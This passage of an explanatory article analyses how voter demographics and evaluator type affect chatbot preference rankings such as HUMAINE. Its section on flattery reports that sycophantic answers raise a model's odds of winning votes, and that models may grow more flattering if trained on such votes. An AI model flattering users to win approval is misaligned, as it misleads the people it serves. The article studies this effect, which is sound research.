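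Post-stratification comes next. If $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population on its axis and $u_{mg}$ is that group's adjustment, model $m$'s strength in the population is

$$\theta_m^{\text{pop}} = \theta_m + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\sum_{\text{axes}}\sum_g w_g\,u_{mg}.$$

The researchers use these strengths to calculate how many points each model would be expected to earn from one comparison with each of the 27 other models, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. They repeat the calculation for many plausible sets of strengths. A model's score is its average number of points, and its probability of being best is the share of repetitions in which it comes first.

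Adding the adjustments assumes that, for example, being over 55 shifts a person's preferences by the same amount whatever their politics. The researchers tested this with tie rates and found that combinations of groups accounted for between 7% and 50% of the variation between groups, depending on the country and the pair of axes. The largest discrepancy, 8.5 percentage points, was among combinations of ethnicity and politics in Britain, but one of those combinations had only 26 votes, which gives its tie rate a standard error of about six points. More importantly, tie rates measure how often people choose a winner, not which model they choose. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the adjustments for individual models add up.

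### First place and differences by age

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. This probability reflects uncertainty from the limited number of votes and treats the fit's assumptions as true. It is not the share of people who preferred the model. Given enough votes, a model that won only 51% of its comparisons with each rival would also have a probability near 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also led the example ranking that LMArena published with its software, so recruiting a more representative group didn't change the winner.

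Further down the ranking, the order depended more on who was voting. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people over 55, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain, while Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in both countries.

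Some movement in the ranks is inevitable, since each group cast only 1,848 to 2,636 votes and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But groups were of similar size on all three axes, so noise alone doesn't easily explain why ranks moved about twice as much with age. Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025), a post announcing an earlier version of the results, stated that group differences were too small to fundamentally alter the top ranks. Young Americans are an exception in the later paper, where a different model ranks first among them.

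The overall ranking also hides how differently some models ranked on the four qualities. xAI's Grok 3 ranked second for task performance but eighth for both communication style and fluidity. Magistral Medium ranked second for fluidity and twelfth for trust and safety. The trust and safety ranking is less certain, because 65% of those comparisons were ties, compared with 10% of the comparisons for overall winner. Many conversations were about subjects such as sport or cooking, which may have given people nothing to judge on trust and safety. Petrova and colleagues also contradict themselves about communication style, stating in one place that Gemini 2.5 Pro led on every quality and in another that a DeepSeek model led on communication style.

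### When nobody knows the right weights

Census shares are the natural weights for a claim about a country, but a company's users may be younger than the population, and their makeup may change. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for a choice that works well under many possible weights. They replace the single winner with a lottery that picks a model at random, using probabilities that maximize the lowest win rate across groups.

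In the invented example above, offering everyone model A would give it only 30% support against B among older people, and offering everyone B would give it 40% support against A among younger people. A lottery that picks A a third of the time and B otherwise would have at least 43% support against either model in both groups, counting a model's comparison with itself as 50%.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on HUMAINE votes they had set aside. It raised the win rates of the ethnic groups with the lowest ones and modestly lowered those of the groups with the highest. People can use the method without agreeing on the weights, but they still have to choose which groups to protect. A lottery that protects ethnic groups may not help age groups, which disagreed more. A buyer who needs a single model can't use a lottery directly, but can use its probabilities to draw up a shortlist.

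### Why demographics can matter for ranks but not for individuals

By June 2026, HUMAINE had collected 50,769 votes with a winner from 23,707 people, covering 51 models. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. It also reports that DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the United States than in Britain, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in Britain.

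These findings are compatible partly because the 1% is about people's style of judging, not which model they choose. Prolific sorted votes by whether all four qualities favoured the overall winner (about 42% of votes), only some did and the rest were ties (41%), or at least one favoured the other model (17%). Individuals tended to judge in the same style each time, but the mix of styles was almost the same across demographic groups. Two groups could have the same mix of styles and still prefer different models.

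The findings would be compatible even if the 1% did refer to people's choices. Suppose a model wins 52% of its American votes and 48% of its British ones, with equally many from each country. The variance of a single vote is about 0.25, and country accounts for $0.02^2 = 0.0004$ of that, or 0.16%. Knowing a voter's country would improve the accuracy of a guess about that vote only from 50% to 52%. But if the win rates of 51 models are spread evenly from 25% to 75%, neighbouring models are one point apart, so a four-point gap equals four places in the ranking. If country explained a full 1% of the variance, the gap would be ten points.

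Prolific's explanation is essentially that a small tilt, though useless for predicting one person's vote, adds up over thousands of votes. Treating a group's average as a description of its members is called the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) similarly found that adding annotators' demographic groups to a program that predicted their individual labels for toxic comments didn't significantly improve its predictions.

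The gaps between the countries are uncertain. With 50,769 votes and 51 models, each model has about 2,000 votes, or roughly 1,000 per country if the countries contributed equally. The difference between a model's win rates in the two countries then has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a gap of three or four points for one model could be due to chance. Related models moved in the same direction, which is better evidence of a difference between the countries. Prolific suggests that Americans favour substance and Britons favour style, but this is only an interpretation of the pattern.

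Prolific also tried to use the conversation to predict which model a person would choose, but never got above about 66% accuracy. It hasn't yet asked the same people to repeat their comparisons, so it can't say whether the choices it failed to predict reflect stable taste or inconsistency. In a separate analysis, one common factor explained 65% of the variation in people's five verdicts. The similarity between these figures is probably a coincidence, though Prolific suspects otherwise. The 65% measures how closely a person's five answers go together, while the 66% measures how well a program can guess one of them, and random guessing would already achieve 50%.

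### Flattery within and between models

A language model scored the HUMAINE conversations for features such as sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts). Prolific then estimated how each feature affected a model's odds of winning a comparison. The odds ratios below are for a difference of one standard deviation between the two models' scores, and a ratio of 1 means no effect.

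| Feature | All votes pooled | After controlling for model strength |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 |

In an otherwise even contest, an odds ratio of 1.33 gives the more sycophantic side a 57% chance of winning, and 1.12 gives it 53%. The pooled figure of 1.33 is higher because it combines a within-model effect with a between-model effect. Within a model, people may reward flattery itself. Between models, those that flatter more may also win more for other reasons.

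A between-model effect can arise even if people don't care about flattery. Suppose a strong model beats a weak one in 70% of comparisons, whichever answer is more flattering, and gives the more flattering answer in 80% of them. The more flattering answer then wins $0.8\times70\% + 0.2\times30\% = 62\%$ of comparisons, an odds ratio of 1.6. Controlling for model strength would bring the odds ratio to 1.

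Prolific attributes about 60% of the pooled effect to differences between models, which matches the fall in the odds ratio from 1.33 to 1.12 when both are converted to logarithms. It blames weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but that would have the opposite effect. If the weak model in the example were the more flattering one 80% of the time, flattering answers would win only 38% of comparisons. For the ratio to fall, the stronger models must have had the higher sycophancy scores in these comparisons. The scoring model may sometimes have counted warmth as flattery, but outsiders can't check because Prolific doesn't release the conversations.

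Even the 1.12 may not be purely the effect of flattery. A model may praise the user more when a conversation is going well, and controlling for the model's overall strength doesn't control for how well each conversation went.

Prolific also recalculated the ranking after removing the estimated effects of sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the old one, which with 51 models still allows every model to move by about two places. The top four stayed the same, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fifth to tenth, and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from ninth to sixth. Prolific calls the adjusted ranking experimental.

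The small overall change is unsurprising, because a model whose answers were consistently one standard deviation more sycophantic than its rivals' would gain only about 20 Elo points at an odds ratio of 1.12. A stable ranking doesn't show that flattery is harmless, because all the models could become more flattering without changing order if developers train them on pooled votes.

### Students, crowdworkers and developers

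Besides age and country, evaluators differ in whether they are students, crowdworkers or experts, and in whether they hold the conversations or read other people's. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, LREC-COLING 2024) compared four groups on 400 conversations with four older chatbots. One group was 46 students who rated conversations they had just held. The others were 8 students, 32 crowdworkers and 3 chatbot developers, who read the conversations afterwards. All four groups rated eight qualities from 1 to 5 and chose between pairs of conversations.

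The groups rarely agreed about individual conversations. Krippendorff's alpha for the ratings of overall quality was 0.23 between the crowdworkers and the students who had held the conversations. But it was only 0.29 among the crowdworkers themselves, so most of the disagreement was between individuals, regardless of group.

To compare the groups' views of the chatbots, the researchers calculated an effect size $E$ for each pair of chatbots, which is the gap between them in standardised units. They then averaged the differences between two groups' effect sizes over all $N$ pairs:

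$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,b')}\big|E_1(b,b')-E_2(b,b')\big|.$$

For ratings, $D$ rarely exceeded 0.2 unless one of the groups was the developers. This is about as small a difference as could be expected, because with 100 conversations per chatbot, two independent samples from the same population would differ by about 0.16 by chance, or somewhat less if they rated the same conversations. Choices between pairs of conversations varied more between groups.

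The developers differed from the other groups by more than 0.4 on many qualities. They saw larger gaps between the chatbots, especially in grammar, where their ratings had an average effect size of 1.10, compared with 0.43 to 0.58 for the other groups. This may be due to their expertise or, since there were only three of them, to their individual habits. For overall quality, their ratings had an average effect size of 0.43, close to the other groups' 0.36 to 0.39.

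$D$ doesn't show whether the groups would have chosen different winners, because it also rises when one group ranks the chatbots in the same order as the other but with wider gaps between them. Finch and colleagues cite an earlier Alexa Prize study that gives evidence on the order. In that study, users' and Amazon employees' average ratings of 15 chatbots had a correlation of 0.93.

Finch and colleagues recommend ratings over pairwise choices because the ratings changed less between groups. Prolific chose pairwise comparisons for HUMAINE because it considers them more reliable than ratings. Both could be right, because a format that reveals small differences between chatbots may also reveal differences between the people judging them. The HUMAINE participants compared models they had just used side by side, whereas three of the four groups in Finch and colleagues' study compared long conversations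 other people had held. Neither study therefore shows which format is better for the other's purpose.
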